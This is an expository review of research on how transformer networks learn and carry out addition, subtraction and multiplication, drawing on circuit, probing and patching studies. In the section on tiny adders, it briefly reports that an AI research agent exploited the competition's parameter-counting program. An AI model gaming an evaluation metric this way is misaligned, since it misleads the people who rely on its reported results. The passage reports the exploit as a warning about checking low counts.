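The hundreds and tens combine to U, so the units determine whether there is a carry. Because the rule can combine labels before the units digit arrives, a network can compute part of the carry while still reading the question. Each answer digit is the last digit of the total when the column's own sum is added to the combined carry from the columns to its right.

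Sixteen of the models did only addition, and each was tested on a million questions. Nine made no errors, four made between one and three, the 15-digit model made 10, the 14-digit model made 199, and the one-layer model made 12,621. These scores don't prove that any model is exact, because a model that made no errors in a million questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7 per million, and there are 10 billion five-digit questions.

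An automated search found components for every part of the procedure in all 27 accurate models that could add. Because the search looked for components that fit the procedure, its results are less convincing than those from activation patching in four models. When the researchers changed only the carry that decided an answer digit, only that digit changed. It didn't change when they swapped in activity from a question with the same carry. They could not establish which head, if any, picks out the deciding column.

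The researchers also tested whether the components they had identified were enough on their own. In a five-digit model, they left 48 of 152 components intact, counting a head or MLP separately at each token position, and replaced the activity of the rest with its average. The model kept 94% of its accuracy. It kept 62% in a harsher test that used activity from other questions instead of averages. When the researchers left 48 random components intact instead, the model lost all its accuracy.

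Several heads delivered the carry, so no single component was necessary for it. In a six-digit model that both added and subtracted, the identified components alone kept only about half the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative answer. Restoring about ten heads that had been missed by ablating one component at a time raised both figures to at least 94%.

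Subtraction has the same structure, with borrows instead of carries and equal digits as the uncertain case. Writing the answer from left to right is harder than in addition because the sign comes first and can change every digit. For example, 325 − 129 is +196, but 325 − 329 is −004. Only two of the seven models trained on subtraction alone made fewer than ten errors per million. Models that learned both operations used many of the same components for each, whether or not they started from a trained addition model.

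In a separate analysis, *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a two-layer network whose first layer adds the digits and whose second layer works out the carries and applies them. The paper compares this to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry. Both studies suggest that the networks add digits and resolve carries at different depths.

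### Adding values instead of digits

A network could also add without computing carries, by turning each string of digits into a quantity, adding the quantities, and turning the result back into digits. Maltoni and Ferrara (2024), in *Arithmetic with language models*, argue that their network works this way, and call it an encoding–regression–decoding machine. They trained a transformer with 701,000 weights on binary sums of numbers from 0 to 127, with the digits reversed. Within 50 passes through three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs, it could add the remaining pairs almost perfectly.

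To see how hard memorizing would be, the researchers trained the same network on the same questions with random answers. After 1,000 passes, it had learned only 87.8% of the answers. It learned addition far faster, so it had evidently found some regularity, though this doesn't show which one.

The value account and the carry account differ on which inputs are similar. In eight-digit binary, the answers to 1 + 126 = 127 and 1 + 127 = 128 differ in every digit but by only one in value. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore withheld whole regions of input pairs from training, instead of random pairs, to test how well the network could fill a gap or extend beyond its training examples. They interpret the results as support for the value account. They also looked for values in the network's internal activity and removed that information to test whether the network depends on it.

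These findings needn't conflict with the carry circuits, since the tasks differ greatly in size. A sum of two numbers up to 127 has 255 possible values, few enough for a network to represent as points along a line. Sums of five-digit numbers have about 200,000 possible values, and sums of ten-digit numbers about 20 billion. Representing these as points along a line would require much finer distinctions than adding column by column. It is therefore more plausible that networks represent sums this way when the numbers are short.

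### Numbers longer than those in training

All these networks can add numbers of the lengths they were trained on, but most can't add much longer ones. Lee and colleagues' models did badly beyond the trained lengths, and when the researchers left one length out of the training data, the models struggled with that length too. The researchers concluded that the models had learned more than memorized answers but less than a flexible procedure.

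One reason transformers can fail on longer numbers is how they represent the order of tokens. A common method, the absolute position code, gives each place in the sequence its own vector. The tens digits are the first and fourth tokens in "49+07", but the second and sixth in "049+007". A network that has learned to add the first token to the fourth will use the wrong tokens in the longer sum.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, tested this with a very small one-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums. It got 92% of them right in the layout it had trained on, but 0.08% when each number had an extra leading zero. Adding the padded versions to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44%, but the model still got almost all real three-digit sums wrong.

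The network next failed on the hundreds digit. In two-digit sums this digit is always 0 or 1, so the network had learned to treat it as a sign of a carry from the tens, and it did the same for 241 + 320. Extra training examples aimed at this mistake corrected it, while an equal number of ordinary examples did not. Accuracy on three-digit sums was still below 5%, because the network now often got the upper digits right and the lower ones wrong. Examples that tied the lower digits to the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries involved, compared with 31% to 42% for an equal amount of control data. Because each repair added training data, these later scores do not measure generalization from two-digit sums alone, but they show that a single failing score on longer numbers can have several causes.

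Researchers have tried to solve the layout problem with position codes based on a digit's place within its own number, so all tens digits get the same mark. McLeish and colleagues combined such a code with reversed numbers and zero padding in 2024, and Quirke and colleagues list it among the designs that achieve near-perfect accuracy. Shintani tried simplified versions of this idea and two related ones, and none got more than 0.02% of the padded sums right. But Shintani's network was tiny and the codes were not faithful copies of the originals, so these results are weak evidence about the full designs.

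Some common position codes seem to make it harder for transformers to handle distances they weren't trained on. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them with other delays. Rotary position codes, which most large language models use, did worst. Networks with no position code did best, since a transformer that reads from left to right can infer some information about order by itself. The task was copying, but adding long numbers also requires a network to find a matching digit at a new distance.

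Leaving out the position code doesn't always work either. Shintani's network without one got only 9% of two-digit sums right, even in the layout it was trained on, perhaps because a single layer isn't enough to work out the order. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* notes that ordinary transformers struggle with longer binary sums unless the input explicitly labels which digits belong together.

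### MathGLM and the limits of random tests

*GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights trained on arithmetic. According to Quirke and colleagues, a version with 10 million weights reached 100% accuracy on integer addition by working in steps. A network of that size could not store the answers to all long sums, so it cannot be using a complete lookup table. Whether its score shows that it learned the rules of addition depends on which sums the test contained.

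Shintani's argument about random tests isn't aimed at MathGLM, but it applies here. Two-digit sums contain all 200 entries of the school method's table. If experimenters withhold a random fifth of these sums, the rest cover every entry, so a simple program that looks up the entries it has seen gets every withheld sum right. The same program gets none right when the withheld sums are chosen for their long carry chains. Success on random withheld sums therefore shows that a network can recombine familiar columns, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar arrangement of them.

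Even with larger numbers, random tests rarely include long carry chains. In sums of two random ten-digit numbers, a carry passes through five or more consecutive columns that sum to 9 about once in 44,000 cases. A test of 10,000 such sums would contain no chain of that length about four times out of five, so a model that fails on every such chain could easily score 100%.

MathGLM may well handle such chains, since it writes out its steps and doesn't have to add in a single forward pass. Only a test on sums chosen for their carries would show whether it does.

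### Adders with a few dozen parameters

A public competition has shown that a transformer can add ten-digit numbers with very few weights, or parameters. Papailiopoulos, one of Lee's co-authors, started it by asking two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could do this, and they produced networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Entries must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the test also includes ten edge cases, such as the longest possible carry chains. The rules forbid outside code that pairs digits or passes carries. In one version of the leaderboard, the smallest network with weights set by hand had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. These counts exclude fixed position codes and count a parameter once even if the network uses it in several places.

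The two figures differ because a transformer can represent solutions that training may not find. Zarechnev and Claude (2026) reduced the trained figure to 57 in *MicroAdder*, a self-published report that credits an AI model as co-author. Their one-layer network reads and writes numbers in reverse. It represents the ten digits as evenly spaced points on a 69° arc, which takes only three parameters. Its MLP has two neurons, and the network failed with only one.

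Here too, the choice of training examples made a large difference. In an earlier version with 75 parameters, only about one training run in ten succeeded. When the share of carry-heavy examples started at 80% and fell on a fixed schedule, all three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded. The final network got all 10,010 test sums right. It is less clear how it handles carries, because the report says in one place that it predicts them from the input digits and in another that it passes them along through the digits it has already written.

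*Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research, reports an even smaller design. In one eight-minute run costing $1.05, the agent designed a five-parameter network that passed all 10,010 tests with each of three random seeds. The network gets its carries entirely from the digits it has already written. In the next session, the agent exploited the program that counts parameters, so low counts in this competition need checking by hand.

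A shortage of parameters therefore can't explain why larger networks have trouble with addition. But the five-parameter adder is built only for ten-digit numbers in one layout, and the leaderboard doesn't test longer numbers.

### A digit the network has never added

Even a sound procedure doesn't help a network with a symbol whose meaning it hasn't learned. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks on sums and differences of two to four digits from 1 to 9, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. They then tested the networks on problems with 0 as an input or as the whole answer, such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and 3 − 3 = 0. In training, 0 had appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10.

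None of the networks learned to handle zero. The researchers tried a transformer with 800,000 weights and three versions of one with 124 million, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2. One version had no language training, another had trained on ordinary web text, and the third had trained on web text without digits or mathematical symbols. In all four networks, accuracy levelled off at a high value on problems without zero but did not improve on problems with zero. Two open models with a billion weights each also failed when the researchers gave them unfamiliar symbols for the digits.

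Language training did help once the arithmetic data included some problems with zero. With 64 such problems among 10,000, the network pretrained on filtered text got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples to reach a given accuracy as the same network without language training (48.5% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 56%). The filtered text still contained number words, because the researchers had converted most numerals into words, so the benefit may come partly from information about numbers in the text rather than from language in general.

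The researchers also withheld each of the other digits in the same way. Across all ten, the network did best on those in the middle and worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, where the digits run from 0 to 7, it did worst on 0 and 7. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the network fills in a missing digit from its neighbours, and they found that middle digits had more neighbours with similar internal representations. If so, the network fails on zero partly because it cannot extend a pattern past its end, much as it fails on numbers longer than those in training.

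## Multiplication and nested expressions: how intermediate results are stored

Multiplication takes more bookkeeping than addition, because one digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. The school method works column by column if one groups the digit products by the column they belong to. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that in 47 × 36 a₀ is 7, a₁ is 4, b₀ is 6 and b₁ is 3. For column k:

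column sum sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

column total tₖ = sₖ + the carry from column k − 1

digit to write = tₖ mod 10

carry to pass on = tₖ / 10, rounded down

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 24 + 21 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
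| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a network adds two numbers, each column has one pair of digits and the carry is 0 or 1. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands column combines four digit products with a carry that depends on the six products to its right. For 9999 × 9999, the carry out of that column is 35.

Writing the answer backwards helps less in multiplication than in addition. An adding network can tell from the digit it has just written whether that column received a carry. In multiplication, the same digit can result from different incoming carries that differ by multiples of ten. If a column's products sum to 49, the network writes 3 whether the incoming carry is 4 or 14, but the outgoing carry is 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. The network therefore has to keep the column total in its internal state or work it out again from the input digits.

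### Training with written steps that gradually disappear

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained networks to multiply without writing the intermediate steps when they answer. Their method, implicit chain-of-thought training, starts with examples that include the steps. For 12 × 34, the network first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed. The researchers then delete the steps from the left, a few tokens at a time, and keep training until only the question and the answer remain.

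With this method, the small version of GPT-2 got 99% of nine-digit by nine-digit products right. The same network trained only on questions and answers got 29% of four-digit products right and 1% of five-digit ones. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 gave worse results, and so did deleting the steps from the end.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used the method to study why ordinary training fails. They looked for the smallest case where the two kinds of training give different results, and settled on four-digit factors and a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products, written with the units digit first. With gradual deletion of steps, the network got all 1,000 test products right. With ordinary training, it got under 1% right, although about 81% of the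 individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better with ordinary training.

The ordinary network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. The four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit were then the only remaining source of error, so training kept adjusting the weights to improve them, but the network never learned them.

### Inside the network that succeeded

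Bai and colleagues compared the two networks by changing one input digit at a time and recording how the logits of each answer digit changed. In long multiplication, an input digit can affect only the answer digits in its own column and the columns to its left. The successful network followed this pattern, but in the other network the middle answer digits did not respond properly to the low-order input digits.

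The researchers also trained linear probes to read the column total from the second layer, just before the network wrote each digit. From the hundreds column to the millions column, the probes made much smaller errors on the successful network than on the other one.

The attention heads suggest how the network gathers the inputs for that total. At a given position, a first-layer head reads one digit from each factor and stores information about the pair there. Second-layer heads later read from the positions that hold the pairs for the current column. In 8331 × 5015, the hundreds column needs 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0. According to the published attention pattern, the network stores the first pair at the units digit of 5015 and the other two at its hundreds digit. It stores the pairs for the tens column at the answer's units digit. The tens products add to 16, which gives a carry of 1, so the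 hundreds total is 15 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 19 and the digit is 9.

Bai and colleagues call the stored items partial products, but a head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit. That average is enough to identify the pair 3 and 5, but another component, presumably an MLP, has to multiply them to get 15. The paper doesn't trace that step.

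The successful network also arranges the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism just before it outputs an answer, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Six waves reproduce these final states almost exactly (a median fit of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). The fit for the input vectors is 0.84, but six waves would fit even ten random numbers at about 0.56 on average. The failed network's final states show no obvious pattern.

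None of these experiments altered a stored pair or a column total inside the network to see whether the answer changed to match. The evidence that this network uses its column totals is therefore weaker than the patching evidence for carries in addition.

### Teaching the column total directly

If the ordinary network fails because it never learns to track the column total, training it to predict that total should help. Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear readout to each of two second-layer heads and added a term to the training loss:

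loss = usual loss + λ × average of (predicted total − true total)²

where λ sets how much the extra term counts. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% without ever seeing written steps. Its attention showed a similar pattern of storing and fetching pairs, and one head also read all the digits it needed at once.

This network still had help that ordinary training doesn't provide, because the experimenters calculated the right total for every column and trained the network towards it. The result shows that the column total is a sufficient hint, but not that a network would discover it by itself or that the network trained with disappearing steps relies on it.

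In the paper, one architecture scored under 1%, 99% or 100% depending on the training method. The architecture can therefore hold a procedure for four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training did not produce it. This rules out the explanation in a University of Chicago summary, which attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results.

How often ordinary training fails depends a lot on the set-up. Deng and colleagues' 29% came from a larger network and, judging by the figures in the two papers, ten times as many examples. They also cite 95% on four-digit products for the two-billion-weight MathGLM without written steps. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports over 99.9% on five-digit products for a very small transformer, after changes that included reversing the answer's digits. The figure of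 under 1% is best read as the result for one small network, one data set and one way of writing the problem.

Written steps don't guarantee success either, if one of them is too large. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network with about 10.6 million weights that had learned single-digit products and could add two numbers almost perfectly. It got no multi-digit products right, because the format required it to sum as many as nine numbers in one step. The paper concludes that six layers are too few for that sum. This is uncertain, because Deng and colleagues' 12-layer network combined up to nine products in a column, and a different training method might have worked with six layers too.

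### Spaces between the digits

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million weights to multiply without written steps or an extra training signal. The training set was a million four-digit products, chosen to include many carries, with answers written leading digit first. With a space between neighbouring digits, the best network got 89% of products right, and two others got 80% and 78%. Without spaces, a single network got 1%.

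A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces between digits, the position that holds one digit must also prepare the prediction of the next. A space carries no value, so its position is free to prepare the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the improvement, but they haven't yet separated it from other explanations, such as the extra positions giving the network more room to compute.

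At the space before each digit, the network's states form a ring or part of one. For the thousands digit, a state's position on the ring after the fourth layer corresponds to the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. By the last layer, the states cluster according to the digit the network is about to write.

To test whether the network uses this carry, the researchers paired problems whose thousands columns had the same or nearly the same sum but received different carries. For example, if the products in the column sum to 49, a carry of 10 gives 59 and the digit 9, while a carry of 5 gives 54 and the digit 4. They copied the network's state after the fifth layer from a carry-5 problem into a carry-10 problem, only at the space before the thousands digit. In 84% of cases, the digit changed to the one the smaller carry implies. In a further test with other differences between the two carries, the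 thousands digit moved by the expected amount from the network's original answer in 95–100% of cases.

The three columns to the left of the thousands gave weaker results. For the ten-thousands digit, copying the state at its own space had no effect until late in the network. In earlier layers, the relevant information was at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, a digit that depends on the same carry.

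The matched problems have equal column sums, so the test can't distinguish a stored carry from a stored column total. Either would be an intermediate result of the school method, so the main conclusion still holds. The test also doesn't show how the network computes the carry. The remaining errors are almost always off by one, which is consistent with a carry stored as an angle and read slightly inaccurately.

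### Laying the products out on a grid

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, where a digit of the answer depends on input digits far away in the sequence. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these distances come from writing the numbers in a single line. On a grid with one cell for each digit product, long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells. Products move diagonally, one cell at a time, to the column where they are added, and carries move one cell along that column.

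Wei trained a network with 321 weights to apply such a local rule repeatedly. The network trained on binary numbers of 2 to 6 digits and made no errors on tests with up to 4,096 digits, where it needed about 4,100 repetitions. Transformers on the same grid learned the single step perfectly, but their answers went wrong when they repeated it on grids larger than those in training.

The small network had an easier task than the ones that learn from questions and answers. Its grid already contained every digit product, and during training a hand-written program supplied the correct next state at each step, so the network only had to learn how to move, add and carry. Wei's result is good evidence that the procedure is small and local, and that an architecture that can repeat a step can extend it to much longer numbers. It does not show whether a network could find the procedure from answers alone.

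### Sub-results in nested expressions

A network that evaluates 4 × 5 + 2 × 3 in steps would find 20 and 6 before 26. In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) looked for such intermediate results in two transformers trained only on 112 million mathematics questions. One was an ordinary transformer with 44 million weights. The other had 49 million weights and an added mechanism for representing structure.

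The researchers used six forms of expression, such as (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, with about 200 single-digit problems for each. If the vector at the plus sign represents the sum, problems with similar sums should have similar vectors there. They did to some extent, and across all six forms the correlation was 0.31 in both networks (1 would be perfect agreement). When the researchers compared the vectors with the result of a different operator in the same problem, the correlation fell to 0.17 in the ordinary transformer and 0.12 in the other network. In the second network, the vector at a division sign matched the sum in the numerator in the first layer and the result of the division in later ones, as the order of operations requires.

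These correlations don't rise with accuracy. The ordinary transformer solved 98.5% of problems of the form (x₁ + x₂ × x₃)/x₄, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.30. On x₁ + x₂ × x₃ it solved only 38%, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.38. Russin and colleagues didn't alter any of the vectors, so their study can't show whether the networks used the sub-results to reach the answer.

Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, trained a six-layer transformer on sums and differences of numbers up to 1,000, then altered its internal values. In expressions of the form a − (b − c), they found a direction in the third layer's activity that closely tracked b. For 617 − (555 − 602) = 664, moving the activity along that direction changed the answer to values between about 200 and 1,000, and the changes largely matched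 those from replacing 555 with another number. A direction in the fourth layer also correlated with b, at 0.81, but moving the activity along it affected the answer much less predictably. However, they altered only the value of a number in the question, not an intermediate result such as 555 − 602.

A closer test of sub-results comes from Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*. Their ten-layer transformers learned to give one digit of a number N written in another base B, where D says which digit. The formula is:

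answer = (N / Bᴰ, rounded down) mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, so the answer is 15. On average, the networks answered 99.83% of new combinations of N and B correctly. At the position of D, probes read both Bᴰ and the quotient N / Bᴰ very accurately, which suggests that the networks compute the formula in stages.

Replacing what the answer positions read from there with activity from a problem with a different N or B never changed the answer, although it should have if those positions received the quotient from there. Activity from a problem with a different D produced that problem's answer in 99.84% of cases. The connection that Darade and Thorat tested therefore carried D and not the quotient, even though a probe could find the quotient where the connection starts. Probes could also read some of these quantities from the networks before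 training, in a few cases nearly as well as after it. A search for the connections the networks need found that N, B and D mostly travel separately and combine only at the answer positions.

Probes don't always mislead in this way. In the small arithmetic networks studied in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), probes and most methods that alter the networks gave the same results about which intermediate quantities the networks used.

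### What current models compute without written steps

Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit products right when it had to answer directly and 77% when it could write out its working. In October 2025, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reported a similar gap in later models. With little or no written reasoning, they were excellent at addition and averages but very poor at multiplication and division. Models spent between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

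At least one newer model can usually multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) reports on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5, that had to answer immediately. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% of four-digit products right after seeing ten solved examples, but almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations.

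These scores can reflect more than one forward pass, because a model that writes a long product as several tokens makes one pass for each, and the later passes can use the digits already written. In nested arithmetic, however, the model has to compute all the intermediate results before it writes the first token of the answer, so it can't use written digits to find them.

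## Arithmetic in language models as many simple rules

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Nobody balances its examples by the number of carries or reverses the digits of the answers, and it uses the same weights to predict every other kind of text. It might therefore learn something quite different from a small network trained only on arithmetic. To find out, Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four open models with no extra training on arithmetic. These models date from 2021 to 2024 and are far weaker than current frontier models, so the results may not apply to those.

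The researchers concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics, in which thousands of neurons each apply a simple rule.

Each prompt had two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four operations and an equals sign. Division was rounded down, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The researchers used only prompts whose answer is a single token, which excludes negative answers and, in the Llama models, answers too large for one token. Because the model writes the whole answer at once, it can't write the 8 of 158 first and use it to work out the 5, as a network that writes its digits in reverse order can.

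### How 226 and 68 reach the same position

Activation patching needs a measure of how much each component matters. Nikankin and colleagues took theirs from *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). Let r be the right answer to the original prompt (158 for "226 − 68 =") and r′ the answer to the prompt that supplies the replacement activity (38 for "21 + 17 ="). P is a number's probability before the replacement and P* its probability afterwards:

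effect = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

The effect is the average of two relative changes, the rise in the probability of 38 divided by its starting value and the fall in the probability of 158 divided by its final value. If patching raises 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers 158 from 90% to 60%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. Because the changes are relative, a component can score high without changing the model's answer, for instance by raising 38 from 0.001% to 0.1%. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, because the same components scored highest with logits instead of probabilities.

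In Llama3-8B, the subtraction starts at the positions of the two numbers, where the first-layer MLP adds numerical details to each token. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. The circuit still worked well when the researchers kept only about 1% of this MLP's neurons.

Attention heads then copy the information to the equals sign. Three heads do this for all four operations: one in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. The researchers also blocked each copied position from receiving information from earlier positions, and the circuit worked as well as before. The position of 68 therefore supplies information about 68 alone, and information about both numbers is first present together at the equals sign in layer 16. Layer 16 is also the first layer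 from which a probe can reliably read the answer. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) patched whole attention modules on additions of three-digit numbers and found that the numbers also arrive in layers 15 and 16.

The model has about half of its 32 layers left to turn 226, 68 and a minus sign into 158. For most operations, very few of its roughly one thousand heads are necessary:

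| Operation | Accuracy of the full model | Heads in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97% | 6 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 96% | 6 | 0.98 |
| Multiplication | 84% | 20 | 0.90 |
| Division | 92% | 6 | 0.96 |

These circuits keep all the MLPs. The circuit that combines the heads for all four operations reached an average faithfulness of 0.96. All these figures come from prompts that the full model answers correctly. That filter matters little for Llama3-8B, which gets most prompts right, but much more for the older models. Pythia-6.9B got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J got 23% and 9%. Their subtraction circuits therefore describe how they solve a small and possibly unusual set of problems.

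In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) found a similar layout in two of Meta's LLaMA2 models. They compared how the models processed sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and the same sentences with the operation removed, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Fewer than 5% of the heads had a marked effect. These heads attended to the numbers and the operator, and later MLPs computed the answer. Accuracy fell by around 70% when the researchers disabled the important heads and MLPs.

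### Rules in single neurons

Because an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, researchers can study the neurons one at a time. When Nikankin and colleagues patched single neurons at the equals sign, very few had a large effect. They then kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer from 16 onwards, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activity of the others in those layers with its average. The circuit still answered correctly, and its faithfulness remained high.

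The important neurons differ between operations, but they overlap more than the researchers' summary suggests. The researchers describe roughly 45% of the neurons for each operation as unique to it. However, the neurons shared by two operations made up, on average, 54% of all the neurons important for either one. If the two sets are the same size, about 70% of the neurons important for one operation are also important for the other.

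At least in GPT-J, some components contribute to arithmetic specifically, rather than to outputting numbers in general. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* ranked the 4,096 values that one MLP adds to the model's state by their effect on the answer. The top 400 for arithmetic overlapped by only 22–23% with the top 400 for retrieving a number from the prompt, and by 9–10% with the top 400 for factual questions, which is about what chance would give.

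To see what a neuron in Llama3-8B responds to, Nikankin and colleagues drew a map of its activity for every pair of numbers. They also checked which numbers its fixed vector promotes, by converting the vector into logits. From the maps they identified five types of rule by eye:

| Type of rule | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in an interval | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
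| Remainder | A number leaves a given remainder | One of the numbers to add leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number has given digits in given places | The sum has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | Both numbers in the prompt are equal | The neuron promotes 0 as the result of a subtraction |
| Multiple results | The result of a division is one of two to four unrelated numbers | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

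The first three types can apply to either number in the prompt or to the result. Some neurons promote the answer directly, which the researchers call a direct heuristic. For example, one neuron in the last layer responds to sums from about 240 to 270, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259.

An indirect heuristic depends on only one of the two numbers, so it cannot identify the answer. For example, a neuron in layer 16 responds when the numbers to add are small, but the numbers it promotes most (922, 169, 322 and so on) have no evident connection to small inputs. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons prepare information for later layers.

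If so, the rules are less of an unordered bag than the name suggests, because some depend on the output of others. A separate study, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), supports this. It found that neurons in lower layers activate neurons in higher ones, and that both raise the probability of the answer. It also found that few attention heads matter for arithmetic and that humans can interpret many of the important neurons.

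### How the researchers labelled the neurons

A program then compared every important neuron with every possible rule. For the rule "the result of the subtraction is between 150 and 180", it listed all the subtractions that fit. With numbers from 0 to 300, these are about 4,200 of the roughly 45,000 subtractions without a negative result. The program then listed the same number of subtractions on which the neuron scored highest. For an indirect rule, the score was the strength of the neuron's response. For a direct rule, it was that strength multiplied by how much the neuron's vector promotes the right answer. If at least 60% of the second list was also in the first, the program labeled the neuron with that rule. A neuron could have several labels.

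For each operation, the program labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons (200 in each of 16 layers). The researchers could not recognize a pattern in the rest. They acknowledge that people chose the categories and that the model may divide up numbers in ways that don't occur to people.

The 60% threshold is also much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that responds at random would match the rule for results between 150 and 180 only about 9% of the time, so a 60% match is strong evidence. But half of all first numbers are even, so a random neuron would match the rule "the first number is even" 50% of the time, and a slight preference for even numbers is enough to reach the threshold. No independent list of correct labels exists, so the researchers chose the threshold by manually estimating how many labels were wrong.

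Some labels are also only rough descriptions. The program labelled one neuron in layer 29 as responding to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8, but the ten numbers the neuron promotes most, including 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16.

### Removing one rule, and removing many

If the labels describe what the neurons do, removing all the neurons with one label should mainly reduce accuracy on prompts that fit that rule. For example, removing the neurons for "the first number is even" should affect prompts like 226 − 68 more than prompts like 227 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule on 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and for most rules it fell more than accuracy on the other prompts did.

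So about two thirds of the answers were still right without the rule. The researchers say this is partly because some neurons miss many of the prompts their rule should cover. They also point out that each prompt fits several rules, so the other rules can still give the right number the highest score.

They therefore also removed several rules at once. For each prompt, they identified the rules that apply to its two numbers and its answer, and zeroed the activity of the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The effect appeared in all four models and was strongest in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B.

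This shows that the labels can predict which neurons matter for a new prompt. It is weaker evidence that the rules work independently. Setting a neuron to zero changes little when its rule doesn't apply to the prompt, because the neuron is already mostly inactive, but has an effect when the rule applies and the neuron is active. The same difference would appear if the neurons were parts of an organized procedure, provided each part responded to a recognizable set of inputs.

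The labels also don't explain how a neuron comes to respond to the result. A single neuron can detect that 226 − 68 lies between 150 and 180 if it receives the approximate sizes of both numbers, because it only has to subtract one from the other and apply a cut-off. Detecting that the result ends in 8 is harder, because the neuron's input must already combine the last digits, 6 and 8, and the label doesn't show how that happens.

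This gap affects a large share of the labels. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same classification to neurons important for addition in Llama-3-8B. Each neuron could have several labels. They counted 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for its remainders and 387 for its range. The most common labels for the numbers being added were digit patterns (222) and ranges (167).

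### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B gets about one in six multiplication problems wrong, and a few percent of addition problems. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. Too few rules might apply to some prompts, or the rules that apply might contribute too little to the right answer, either because a neuron fails to respond when it should or because its vector barely promotes that answer.

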